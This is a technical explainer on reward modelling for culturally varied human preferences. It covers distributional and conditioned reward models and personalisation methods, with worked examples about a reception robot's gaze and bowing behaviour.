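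Even a well-chosen percentile for the whole world leaves more people uncomfortable in some countries than in others. In the earlier invented example, the standard deviation was 17 cm between country averages and 40 cm between individuals within a country. If the robot stands at 172 cm everywhere, it is too close for about 9% of people in a country whose average is 17 cm below the world's, and for about 31% in one whose average is 17 cm above it.

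### When the midpoint satisfies nobody

Averaging works well for distance because a compromise usually does little harm. If half of the visitors want the robot at 95 cm and half at 125 cm, a robot at 110 cm is 15 cm off for everyone. By Welsch's figures, discomfort would rise by about 20 points out of 100 for people who want more space and by about 7 for the others. The same is probably true of volume, speaking speed and the length of a greeting, at least when the groups' preferences aren't too far apart.

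Other norms have no useful midpoint. If some people expect a robot to pass them on the left in a corridor and others on the right, a robot that drives down the middle will run into both. Half a bow may look careless to people who expect a full one and odd to people who expect none. With norms like these, a gesture's meaning depends on the whole form, so even a small departure removes most of its value.

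Suppose culture A values no bow at 1.0, half a bow at 0.2 and a full bow at 0, while culture B values a full bow at 1.0, half a bow at 0.2 and no bow at 0. If 60% of raters are from culture A, the average values are 0.6 for no bow, 0.4 for a full bow and 0.2 for half a bow. Averaging the values therefore ranks the half bow last, which is correct, whereas averaging the raters' preferred bow angles would produce something close to a half bow.

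These raters' comparisons would follow the same pattern as those in the gaze example. In both cases, 60% rank the options in one order, 40% rank them in reverse, and everyone puts the middle option second. But brief glances are a good compromise and half a bow is a bad one, so a developer can't tell from comparisons of this kind whether to choose the middle option.

The developer can tell the two examples apart by asking raters to choose between the middle option and a coin toss that gives them either their favourite or their least favourite. The coin toss is worth 0.5 on average to everyone in both examples. Raters from both cultures would choose brief glances over the coin toss, but they would choose the coin toss over half a bow.

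## Keeping the spread of opinion in the reward model

An ordinary reward model gives a robot's steady gaze a single score, so it can't show that 60% of raters like it best and 40% like it least. A distributional reward model gives each option a spread of scores. The developer can then see which options divide raters before deciding how the robot should handle those options.

### How distributional preference learning works

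Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. Like pooled training, it uses anonymous comparisons between two options. Only the output of the reward model changes, and they built two versions of it.

The mean-and-variance version outputs two numbers for each option a, an average score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). Together these describe a bell curve. To predict a comparison, the model treats the options' scores as independent draws from their two curves. When a rater chose a over b, the penalty is

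−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

The top of the fraction is a's average lead, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. Φ turns the result into the probability that a's draw is higher. Suppose a leads by 1 point on average. If both standard deviations are 0.5, a has a 92% chance of winning under the model, and the penalty is 0.08 when a wins and 2.54 when b does. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance is 64%, and the penalties are 0.45 and 1.02. Wide spreads therefore fit better when raters often pick the option with the lower average.

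The categorical version drops the bell curve. It fixes n evenly spaced scores (ten in the researchers' experiments) and outputs the probability p_i(a) that option a has the i-th score. The penalty is

−log Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) × p_j(b) × w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if the i-th score is higher than the j-th, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. The double sum goes through every pair of scores the two options could have and adds up the probability that a comes out ahead. Because the probabilities can take any shape, this version can represent two opposed camps, which a single bell curve cannot.

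In both versions, the spread represents differences in hidden context, such as who the rater was, rather than a shortage of data. It should therefore not shrink to zero with more comparisons.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance,

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

Var[μ(a)] measures how much the average scores differ from one option to another, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within an option. r² is the share of the variation in scores that the options account for, and the rest, 1 − r², is due to hidden context. In the gaze example, r² is 0.12, because opinions about the same gaze differ far more than the three averages do.

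### A test with two rating criteria

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. When a model is trained on both halves without labels for which criterion applied, the criterion is hidden context.

In the original data, however, the user's request usually revealed the criterion, because most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. When it applied the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

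| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, even though neither had any record of the criteria. The two columns also show that r² can't be interpreted on its own. A value of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and from a single criterion in the other, so a developer needs a comparison case fitted in the same way. The researchers also found that judging replies by the low end of their spread made the reward model less likely to favour harmful ones.

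This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, artificial conflict, but two cultures' views on gaze might conflict less consistently. Half of the labels here also came from a machine.

### What the spread adds in the gaze example

If raters score the robot's options directly, the spreads are easy to calculate.

| Option | Average | Variance | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation |
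|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gaze | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Brief glances | 0.76 | 0.0024 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Averted gaze | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.49 | −0.09 |

A cautious rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, as in the last column, or judges each option by a low percentile of its scores. Both versions pick brief glances. The plain average does too with these numbers, but the cautious rule is more robust. If culture A valued brief glances at 0.5 instead of 0.8, their average would drop to 0.58 and a steady gaze would have the higher average. The cautious rule would still choose brief glances, scoring them 0.48 against 0.11 for a steady gaze.

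None of this is visible in the comparisons, where every pair of options splits 60/40. The categorical model can reproduce those splits in contradictory ways. Here are two, using scores from 1 to 10:

| Option | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gaze | 60% at 10, 40% at 1 | 100% at 5 |
| Brief glances | 100% at 5 | 60% at 4, 40% at 9 |
| Averted gaze | 60% at 2, 40% at 9 | 60% at 3, 40% at 10 |

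Both solutions fit the comparisons perfectly. The first is roughly right. In the second, people agree about the steady gaze and disagree about brief glances, and a rule that compares the bottom of each spread would choose the steady gaze.

More comparisons of these three options won't help, but comparisons with other options might. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, everyone agreed about 80% of the options and disagreed sharply about the rest, and the method found wide spreads for the disputed ones. The undisputed options serve as reference points. If an option wins half of its comparisons against the worst of them and half against the best, its raters must be split into two camps. A developer could add some robot behaviours that everyone ranks alike, from ignoring the visitor to greeting them promptly, and have raters compare each gaze with those.

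### Learning the spread from real raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the disagreements come from real people. They measured how often each model predicted a rater's choice, and how well it distinguished pairs on which raters strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. On the second measure, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

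| Reward model | MultiPref: choices predicted | MultiPref: disputes detected | HelpSteer2: choices predicted | HelpSteer2: disputes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all raters' answers | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance version | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Revised mean-and-variance version | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Categorical, trained on 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

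The Bradley-Terry model was slightly worse than chance at detecting disputes, because the gaps between its scores were about as large for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. The original mean-and-variance version detected disputes a little better but became poor at predicting choices.

The revised version uses ties and the strength of each preference, which the original ignored. It also allows the scores of two similar replies to rise and fall together, by reducing the variance of their difference. This fixes part of the independence problem, but the correction can't be negative, so it can't represent scores that move in opposite directions. The gaze example needs this, because anyone who likes a steady gaze dislikes an averted one. The best detector was the model trained directly on scores, which again favours collecting ratings, although even its 0.65 is modest.

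Part of the difficulty is that comparisons don't fix the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Their solution is to add two coarse labels, or anchors, for each option, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let t₁ and t₂ be the scores needed to pass each test, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of raters who say the option passes. The standard deviation is then

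s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂),

and the average is t₁ + s × z₁. If 84% call an option acceptable and 50% call it good, s is about one step between the two thresholds. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% good, s is about two steps.

On four datasets with split votes, adding anchors usually improved the reward models. With MultiPref, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72% for Bradley-Terry to as much as 82%, though on another, one version with anchors scored 58% compared with 59%. The anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about good answers. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing among replies by a lower percentile gave better results, but they used another reward model to measure quality.

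The formula also fails in the gaze example. Sixty per cent of raters would call a steady gaze good and the other 40% would call it unacceptable. The same share passes both tests, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. A bell curve assumes that most people are near the middle, but there may be no one there when a norm splits two cultures. In that case a developer needs a model that allows several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one, which produced several peaks more often for HelpSteer2 replies on which raters disagreed strongly.

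Predicting disagreement about a new case is harder than measuring it in one people have already rated. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual variance was only about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Models that learned the full distribution of ratings captured more of the pattern than models trained to predict the variance alone, which tended to fit noise. The noise is large when each case has few raters. By the standard formula in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), an estimate of a true share of 60% has a standard error of 24 percentage points with four raters and 5 with 100.

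### What to do about a wide spread

The simplest response is to choose an option that few people dislike, as the cautious rule does with brief glances. But too much caution produces bad compromises. In the bowing example, half a bow is worth 0.2 to everyone, while not bowing has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score for not bowing to 0.11, below the half bow's 0.2, so the robot would give the half bow that nobody wants. Subtracting half a standard deviation leaves 0.36, and the robot wouldn't bow. With that milder penalty, the robot would still choose brief glances in the gaze example, even if culture A valued them at only 0.5.

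Percentile rules can overlook small groups. A rule based on the 10th percentile, for example, ignores any group that makes up less than a tenth of the raters, however badly it fares. The developer should therefore set the percentile below the share of raters in the smallest group worth protecting.

A system that can talk may do better to ask users what they prefer. A chatbot drafting a letter can ask how formal it should be, but it would be impractical for a reception robot to ask each visitor how long to look at them. Developers who use AI judges to grade chatbots may accidentally train them not to ask. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to ambiguous requests. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked what the user meant averaged 6.9.

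A wide spread may also mean that the scenario leaves out a relevant detail. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the options with the widest spreads to find out why. If raters disagree about a steady gaze because they imagined different occasions, specifying the occasion should narrow the spread and raise r². If no detail the robot can detect narrows the spread, and the wrong choice could seriously offend someone, the robot can leave the case to a human receptionist.

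To choose between these responses, a developer needs to know what kind of disagreement the spread contains. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous comparisons can't show this. A 50/50 split could come from raters who waver, from fixed camps, or from people who have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer. Repeating a question to the same rater can distinguish wavering from fixed camps, but people with no preference answer as inconsistently as those who waver, so identifying them requires a "can't choose" button.

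Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many raters choose neither option, the system should ask for more information or abstain. If few do but the lasting disagreement is large, it should adapt to the person. Otherwise the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it away. They measure lasting disagreement as twice the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. In the gaze example, different raters disagree 48% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the lasting disagreement is 0.96 for every pair of options. Under the rule, the system should therefore adapt to the visitor. But a developer can't learn from the rule that brief glances would suit both cultures, because that depends on how much each culture values them.

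The researchers tested the rule only on simulated raters. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence on a single question whose true values are 0.1 away from the rule's thresholds, though far fewer were enough in the simulations.

### Sampling in proportion to opinion

A system can reproduce the spread of opinion in its behaviour instead of choosing one option. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of options, the total weight of the reward models that favour one option equals the share of raters who favour it. The developer then trains one assistant per reward model and can pick an assistant at random for each request, in proportion to the weights.

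The method doesn't require rater identities. It adds reward models one at a time and fits each to the error the earlier ones left. On four datasets, two to four reward models often matched the split in raters' opinions better than any single model that always picks a winner could.

The gaze example needs only two, one for each culture's ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But other sets match the comparisons equally well. Suppose 20% of people ranked the options steady, brief, averted; 40% ranked them steady, averted, brief; and 40% ranked them brief, averted, steady. Every pair would still split 60/40, yet 40% of people would rank brief glances first, instead of nobody. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't recover the true mixture or how many people rank each option first.

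Sampling answers in proportion to their popularity suits simulated surveys, where no answer depends on the others. Halpern and colleagues also recommend it for creative work, where always giving the most popular answer makes the results alike.

Sampling from the raters' views fails for conventions that work only if everyone follows the same one. Suppose 60% of the world's raters prefer to pass on the left in a corridor and 40% on the right, but everyone in one building passes on the left. A robot that sampled from the raters' views would get in people's way 40% of the time. Two such robots would choose incompatible sides in 48% of their meetings, while two that always kept left would never clash. Even where 60% of passers-by keep left and 40% keep right, sampling matches them only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always keeping left.

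Gaze conventions are less strict than those for corridor traffic, but people still need to be able to interpret a gaze. A visitor who gets a steady gaze on Monday and an averted one on Tuesday may think they have done something wrong. Sampling also has a lower average value than brief glances (0.52 versus 0.76) if visitors have the same mix of cultures as the raters.

Some researchers now try to predict the share of people who would give each survey answer without asking anyone. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) always sorts people by age and gender, and a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant to the question. The method combines these characteristics into groups, estimates each group's size from national statistics and removes implausible combinations. The language model then writes several different perspectives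 for each group and answers the question from each one. The method averages these answers within groups and then across groups.

They compared the results with survey answers from 131 countries, using a distance measure where 0 means the shares of each answer are identical. Across four language models, their method came 8 to 26% closer to the real shares than an earlier one that used a single answer distribution per community, but the distance was still about 0.27 to 0.29 on the full set of questions. On a yes-or-no question, that is at least the difference between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 split.

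Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the groups with more weight, which would make weighting by size less accurate. The method also calculates group sizes as if characteristics such as religion and ethnicity were independent, and in many countries they aren't. A country's true spread of opinion still depends on how large its groups are, so the result doesn't justify giving small groups an equal say. The questions concern politics and values, so a developer would have to check the method against real ratings before using it for manners.

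### Keeping each rater's views together

A separate spread for each option does not show who holds which view. The variances of 0.24 for a steady gaze and for an averted gaze could come from the same people or from different ones. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that this matters whenever a system makes several choices that affect the same person.

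Suppose the robot looks at a visitor once on arrival and once on departure, and the values of the two looks are added. A steady gaze followed by an averted one gives every visitor a total of 1. Two steady gazes give visitors from culture A a total of 2 and visitors from culture B a total of 0. Someone who knew only the spread of values for each look, and treated the two looks as independent, would calculate that 24% of visitors get a total of 0 from the mixed gazes and only 16% from the two steady ones. The real figures are 0% and 40%, so they would wrongly conclude that two steady gazes are fairer.

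Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of reward functions that each score every option from one consistent point of view. They treat each comparison as a separate goal and call a reward function Pareto-optimal if no other gets all the same comparisons right plus at least one more. They prove that, without noise, the best behaviour for each group is Pareto-optimal, so a search of the Pareto-optimal candidates should include it.

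The search starts with random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those among them that get the second right, and so on until one is left. If no remaining candidate gets a comparison right, the search skips that comparison. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one takes priority, so different orders favour different groups. The search repeats this process to fill a new pool of candidates, then alters them slightly at random before the next round.

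In one test, simulated raters disagreed about which of two doors an agent should use to reach a goal. The method learned routes through both doors, while a comparison method learned to use only one. In another test, the method produced some robot arm movements suited to people who wanted speed, others suited to people who wanted safety, and some good compromises. The researchers invented the groups in both tests, and real cultural groups are less distinct.

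The argument also has a gap, because some Pareto-optimal reward functions belong to no group, even though every group's best reward function is Pareto-optimal. In the gaze example, a rater from culture A might prefer a steady gaze to brief glances in the first comparison, and a rater from culture B might prefer an averted gaze to brief glances in the second. The surviving candidates would then rank brief glances last, which no rater does.

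A code that links each rater's answers prevents this mistake, because the developer can require each reward function to fit every answer from the raters it represents. The robot then has to work out which reward function suits a given visitor. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues choose the function using a small set of comparisons from the group concerned. A new visitor has supplied no comparisons, so the robot needs another clue, such as the country it is in.

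## Training the reward model to judge by culture and situation

If the robot can tell which preferences a visitor is likely to have, it can do better than brief glances for everyone. That requires conditioning. With a description of the circumstances, c, as an extra input, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(i preferred to j | c) = σ(r(i, c) − r(j, c)).

The description of culture and situation, c, must be able to raise one option's score and lower another's. A reward model that only added a fixed amount for each country, scoring option i as r(i) + s(c), would rank the options the same way everywhere, because s(c) cancels out of every comparison. Anything that c leaves out remains hidden context. Training still ranks options by Borda count among raters with the same c, so if one description covers two opposed groups, the larger group can decide the result for both.

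### What to condition on

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 90 societies and found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies, so a developer should start with the situation. The table gives examples for a reception robot.

| Information | What it might change | How the robot could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Which side of a corridor to use | Set at installation |
| Occasion | Whether small talk is welcome | Type of building, calendar |
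| Relationship | How formally to greet someone | Record of earlier visits |
| Role | How closely to watch someone's face (a nurse's robot may need to) | The job it has |
| Language | Whether to repeat an offer after a polite refusal | The visitor's speech |
| Stated wishes | Almost anything | The visitor's own words |

Nationality is easy to record but predicts individual preferences poorly, as in the invented distance example. A passport doesn't show where its holder grew up or which customs they kept, and a record of ancestry would have combined the two Persian-speaking groups in the taarof study. Language is a good clue to customs tied to one language, such as taarof, but a weaker one when the visitor speaks English or Arabic, which people use in many countries with different manners.

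A developer can test whether an input is useful by fitting the reward model with and without it, then comparing how well the two versions predict the choices of new raters. Testing on more answers from the same raters would overstate the input's usefulness, because a detailed description can identify individual raters.

### Labels from written norms

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to judge appropriate behaviour in different cultures. The team took 1,636 norms from three existing datasets, one of which covers only food customs. For each norm, a language model generated up to three settings that differed in time, place and company. It then wrote a scene and a question that called for the norm without mentioning it. A second model tried to answer without seeing the norm, and a third checked whether the scene revealed the norm or contained too few clues. After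 revising or discarding the faulty scenes, the team had 4,192 scenes from 19 cultures.

To get comparisons, the team had a range of language models answer each question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 5, using the norm as a reference. They then paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones from the same scene, left out ties, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs. The resulting reward model takes the culture, the scene and the question as inputs.

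They tested it by best-of-16 selection, in which a chatbot writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The first test, NormCompass, contains 222 of their own scenes. The second, CultureForest, comes from another project.

| Method of choosing among 16 answers | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
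| Best general reward model on NormCompass, 70 billion parameters | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |

CRISP beat the best general model on NormCompass by a small margin, though with a far smaller model. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice. One of the team's examples suggests why. At a farewell party in a German office, the reference norm is to open a gift on receiving it. General reward models preferred an answer that thanked everyone warmly and saved the gift for later, which sounds polite but breaks the norm.

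GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training data and graded the NormCompass answers, so some of CRISP's advantage on NormCompass may come from learning that model's tendencies. Its scores agreed with people's about as well as people's scores agreed with each other, but agreement on how to grade an answer doesn't establish how many Germans would open the gift.

The labels also leave out disagreement within a culture, because each scene has only one reference norm. Suppose 60% of Germans would open the gift at once and 40% would wait. Comparisons from German raters would give opening it a reward lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If every CRISP label favours opening it, a larger lead always lowers the training penalty, so training treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one. A distributional reward model couldn't recover the split either, because the labels don't record it.

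Yuan and colleagues also used CRISP to train chatbots. One small model's NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 when they added a reward for identifying the relevant norm. But in scenes where a chatbot had clearly identified the norm before training, its answers got worse on average, though the added reward made the drop smaller. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because scenes selected for a good first result tend to go a little worse the second time.

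### Labels from native raters

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people instead. They assembled 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in the corresponding languages. Some came from existing datasets, and native speakers studying abroad wrote others about customs and everyday knowledge after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Nine language models answered each question, and native raters scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations.

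Guo and colleagues paired each question's best answer with its worst and trained chatbots on the pairs without a separate reward model. The language of the question indicates which culture is relevant. On a 10-point scale, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on Chinese questions rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while Mistral 7B's average on Japanese questions stayed at about 2.3. The researchers conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before training on preferences can help. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral started only slightly below Llama on the Chinese questions and gained less than 0.1.

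Chatbots trained on CARE usually did better than those trained on general preference data, even when the general datasets were several times larger. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of pairs, training on an even mix of questions about home and foreign cultures gave better results on the home culture than training on questions about the home culture alone. A developer who wants a reward model to judge by culture should therefore train one model on all the cultures' data, with culture as an input, before considering separate models.

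CARE has very few raters for each culture. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings, and a few others checked a sample and largely agreed. But if a culture is split 60/40 on a norm, two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time, including 16% of the time on the minority view. High agreement between a few students who have all lived abroad therefore doesn't rule out a split in their home culture.

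### Does the model recognise the custom?

A reward model can predict its training labels without learning the custom. It might, for example, give extra points to any answer that mentions Japan. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test for such problems. It has 8,576 questions from ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. Each question has one good answer and three worse ones, which language models wrote after receiving cultural information that didn't match the question. Random guessing would pick the good answer 25% of the time. The best judge, a large general language model, picked it 76.5% of the time, and the best reward model that outputs a plain score did so 73.0% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest.

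The researchers then edited answers and measured how the scores changed. One edit altered the custom but kept the name of the culture. The others kept the custom but removed the name, translated the answer or reworded it. The best reward models' scores changed most when the custom was altered, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the other edits. Training a chatbot on the weaker models' scores could therefore teach it to mention the right country without describing its manners correctly.

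To correct this, the team trained language models to write down criteria for a culturally appropriate answer before choosing between two answers. Training rewards a correct verdict with +1 and a wrong one with −1, and adds a second term for the criteria:

average over the verdict's tokens of [log P(correct verdict | criteria) − log P(correct verdict)].

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time. If the criteria raise the probability of a one-token correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.8, the term is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If they don't change the probability, the term is zero.

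On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%. A rival method reached 75.5% when the team retrained it on the same data, so the criteria probably account for only a few points of the gain. The second term rewards any criteria that make the right verdict more likely, including false ones. Still, someone who knows the culture can read the criteria and spot a mistake, which isn't possible with a bare score.

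*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write down the norms that apply to a situation and a separate model, which the team left unchanged, to answer using those norms. For a question about sunscreen, the first model might add that modest clothing is the local norm. The team trained the first model on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Many of the norms appeared in three scenes: before anyone had acted, after someone had followed the norm, and after someone had broken it. This was meant to stop the model from treating whatever people do in a scene as the norm.

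An AI judge found at least one claim that matched a reference norm in 52% of answers to a set of cultural questions when the model had no help, and in 77% when it had NORMCRAFT. Two people also graded answers to 50 of the questions. They found a match in 73% of the NORMCRAFT answers and in 75% of the answers that used norms from a version of the same model without the special training, which had only seen three examples. The difference could easily be chance, but the result leaves little evidence that the training helps more than a good prompt.

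There are also only about five norms for each place (610 norms across 124 places). NORMCRAFT has no measure of confidence and no procedure for conflicting norms, so a wrong norm can enter the answer unchecked. Its advantage is that a user can see the norm and dispute it. A developer could use the same step for a reward model by adding the written norm to c, ideally with the share of local raters who accept it.

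### Correcting a general reward model

Country data are often too scarce to train a reward model from nothing. The method of Oh and colleagues, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), starts from a general or "global" reward model and adjusts it with one country's comparisons from PRISM. Let r_g be the global model's score, y₊ the reply that a rater from the country preferred, and y₋ the other reply. A filter keeps the comparison only if

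σ(r_g(y₊) − r_g(y₋)) < τ.

The left side is the probability, under the global model, of the rater's choice. With τ = 0.5 the filter discards every comparison on which the global model already ranks the replies as the rater did. A looser value of 0.7 worked better and kept 58% of the data. Each remaining comparison then gets the weight

W = min(exp((r_g(y₊) − r_g(y₋))/β), 1),

and contributes −W × log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)) to the training penalty, where r is the country's new reward model. When the global model agrees with the rater, W is 1. If it scores the rater's choice half a point lower than the alternative, W is 0.61 at β = 1, and if it scores it 2 points lower, W is 0.14. A larger β makes the weights more equal.

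The table shows how often each version predicted raters' choices, averaged over seven countries.

| Training | All comparisons | Comparisons on which raters and the global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on country data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

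The full method beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 percentage points overall. Keeping a random selection of the same number of comparisons did worse, so the choice of comparisons matters. But the gain disappeared with Tülu 3, a larger and newer global model, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.9% and the tuned version of the full method scored 61.8%. All the conversations were also in English, although most people in Chile or Mexico would not use English with a chatbot.

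The last column shows that the method learns little about what is distinctive in a country. Where local raters contradict the global model, the tuned version still matches their judgments less than 30% of the time. Oh and colleagues regard a high figure there as a possible sign of bias, which is reasonable for their data. The replies with the most extreme scores included one with stray computer code and one full of crude language, so some sharp disagreements were probably mistakes.

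With a custom like taarof, though, the weights could leave the raters who know it with almost no influence. If a global model scores "thank the driver and keep the money" 3 points above insisting on paying, a Persian speaker's choice to insist gets a weight of 0.05 at β = 1. It would take 20 such choices to count as much as one choice between responses that the global model scored equally. New Zealand's results suggest that the problem may not be limited to such cases. Its accuracy was highest, at 63.2%, with β = 4, which gave the most nearly equal weights that the team tried, but this was less than one point better than ordinary fine-tuning.

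Agreement among local raters would be a safer guide than agreement with the global model. If each rater independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least nine out of ten choose the wrong reply is about one in 110 million. A comparison with that much local support should keep its full weight, however low the global model scores the chosen reply. PRISM can't provide this check, but a developer who collects new ratings can have several people from each culture judge the same pair.

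### Learning one person's preferences

A system can infer a person's preferences from a few of their choices instead of asking where they come from. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, VPL, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network summarises several comparisons by the same person as a short list of numbers, z, which the reward model takes as an input in place of c.

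The encoder outputs a bell curve over possible values of z instead of a single value, and the width of the curve measures the uncertainty about the person. Training fits both networks together and penalizes curves that are too far from a standard bell curve. The training data must show which answers came from the same person, but the method uses no demographic data.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, some of whom judged chatbot replies by helpfulness and others by honesty. When the two types disagreed, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, while pooled and distributional reward models predicted about 50%. With four types of user, VPL's accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 53% for pooling. Real people are less consistent than these simulated users and don't fall neatly into two or four types.

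The uncertainty over z also helps in choosing questions. In simulated control tasks, VPL performed equally well with half as many questions when it picked the ones expected to reveal most about the user. In the gaze example, one choice between a steady and an averted gaze would identify a visitor's culture, while a question on which both cultures agree, such as whether to ignore visitors altogether, would reveal nothing about it.

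But training can leave z unused, which brings back a single set of scores for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when each person supplies few comparisons and the reward model is very flexible. Their remedy pairs each real rater with an imaginary one who makes the opposite choice in every comparison, and trains the encoder to give the two clearly different values of z. A developer can detect the problem by giving the model another person's z and checking whether its predictions change.

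Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that people's preferences are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Each pattern k has an ideal point p_k, a location in a space of possible answers, and person i's own ideal point is

a_i = Σ w_ik × p_k,

where the weights w_ik are positive and add up to 1. People prefer the option closer to their ideal point. For a new user, the system leaves the patterns alone and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer answers than training a new reward model.

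When the researchers tinted images to create two groups with different colour preferences, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single set of preferences. On real people's choices between text summaries, using five preference patterns instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the strict instructions given to the raters, which may have removed differences of taste before training began. If they are right, a developer who wants to learn cultural differences should avoid telling raters in detail what a polite answer looks like. In simulations with too little data per person, PAL's extra patterns made predictions worse.

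Although a reception robot can't question every visitor, it could learn about the people who pass it every day.

### How sure the robot has to be

In the gaze example, suppose the robot identifies a visitor's culture correctly with probability q and uses that culture's favourite gaze. A correct identification is worth 1 and a mistake is worth 0, so the average value is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

Brief glances for everyone are worth 0.76, so conditioning is better only if q is above 0.76. If a mistake is worth m instead of 0, the threshold for q becomes (0.76 − m)/(1 − m). If m = −1 because a wrong guess offends people, the robot has to guess right more than 88% of the time for conditioning to be better.

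Nationality could easily fail this test. Suppose 80% of the people in each of two countries follow their country's usual gaze custom and the rest follow the other country's. If the robot guesses nationality from appearance and is right 90% of the time, it chooses the right gaze in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The robot would do better to give everyone brief glances.

The robot doesn't have to guess every visitor's culture. If p is the probability that a visitor comes from culture A, a steady gaze has an expected value of p, an averted gaze 1 − p, and brief glances 0.7 + 0.1p. A steady gaze is best when p is above 0.78, an averted gaze when p is below 0.27, and brief glances in between. Suppose the robot is 95% sure about half of its visitors and knows only the 60/40 split for the rest. Guessing every time gives an average value of 0.775, only slightly better than using brief glances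 for everyone. Guessing only when it is sure, and using brief glances otherwise, gives 0.855.

These averages can hide a loss for one culture. If the robot recognises 95% of visitors from culture A but only 55% of those from culture B, overall accuracy is 79%, which passes the test. But visitors from culture B get an average of 0.55, less than the 0.7 that brief glances would have given them. Smaller groups usually have less training data, so the developer should calculate the break-even point separately for each group.

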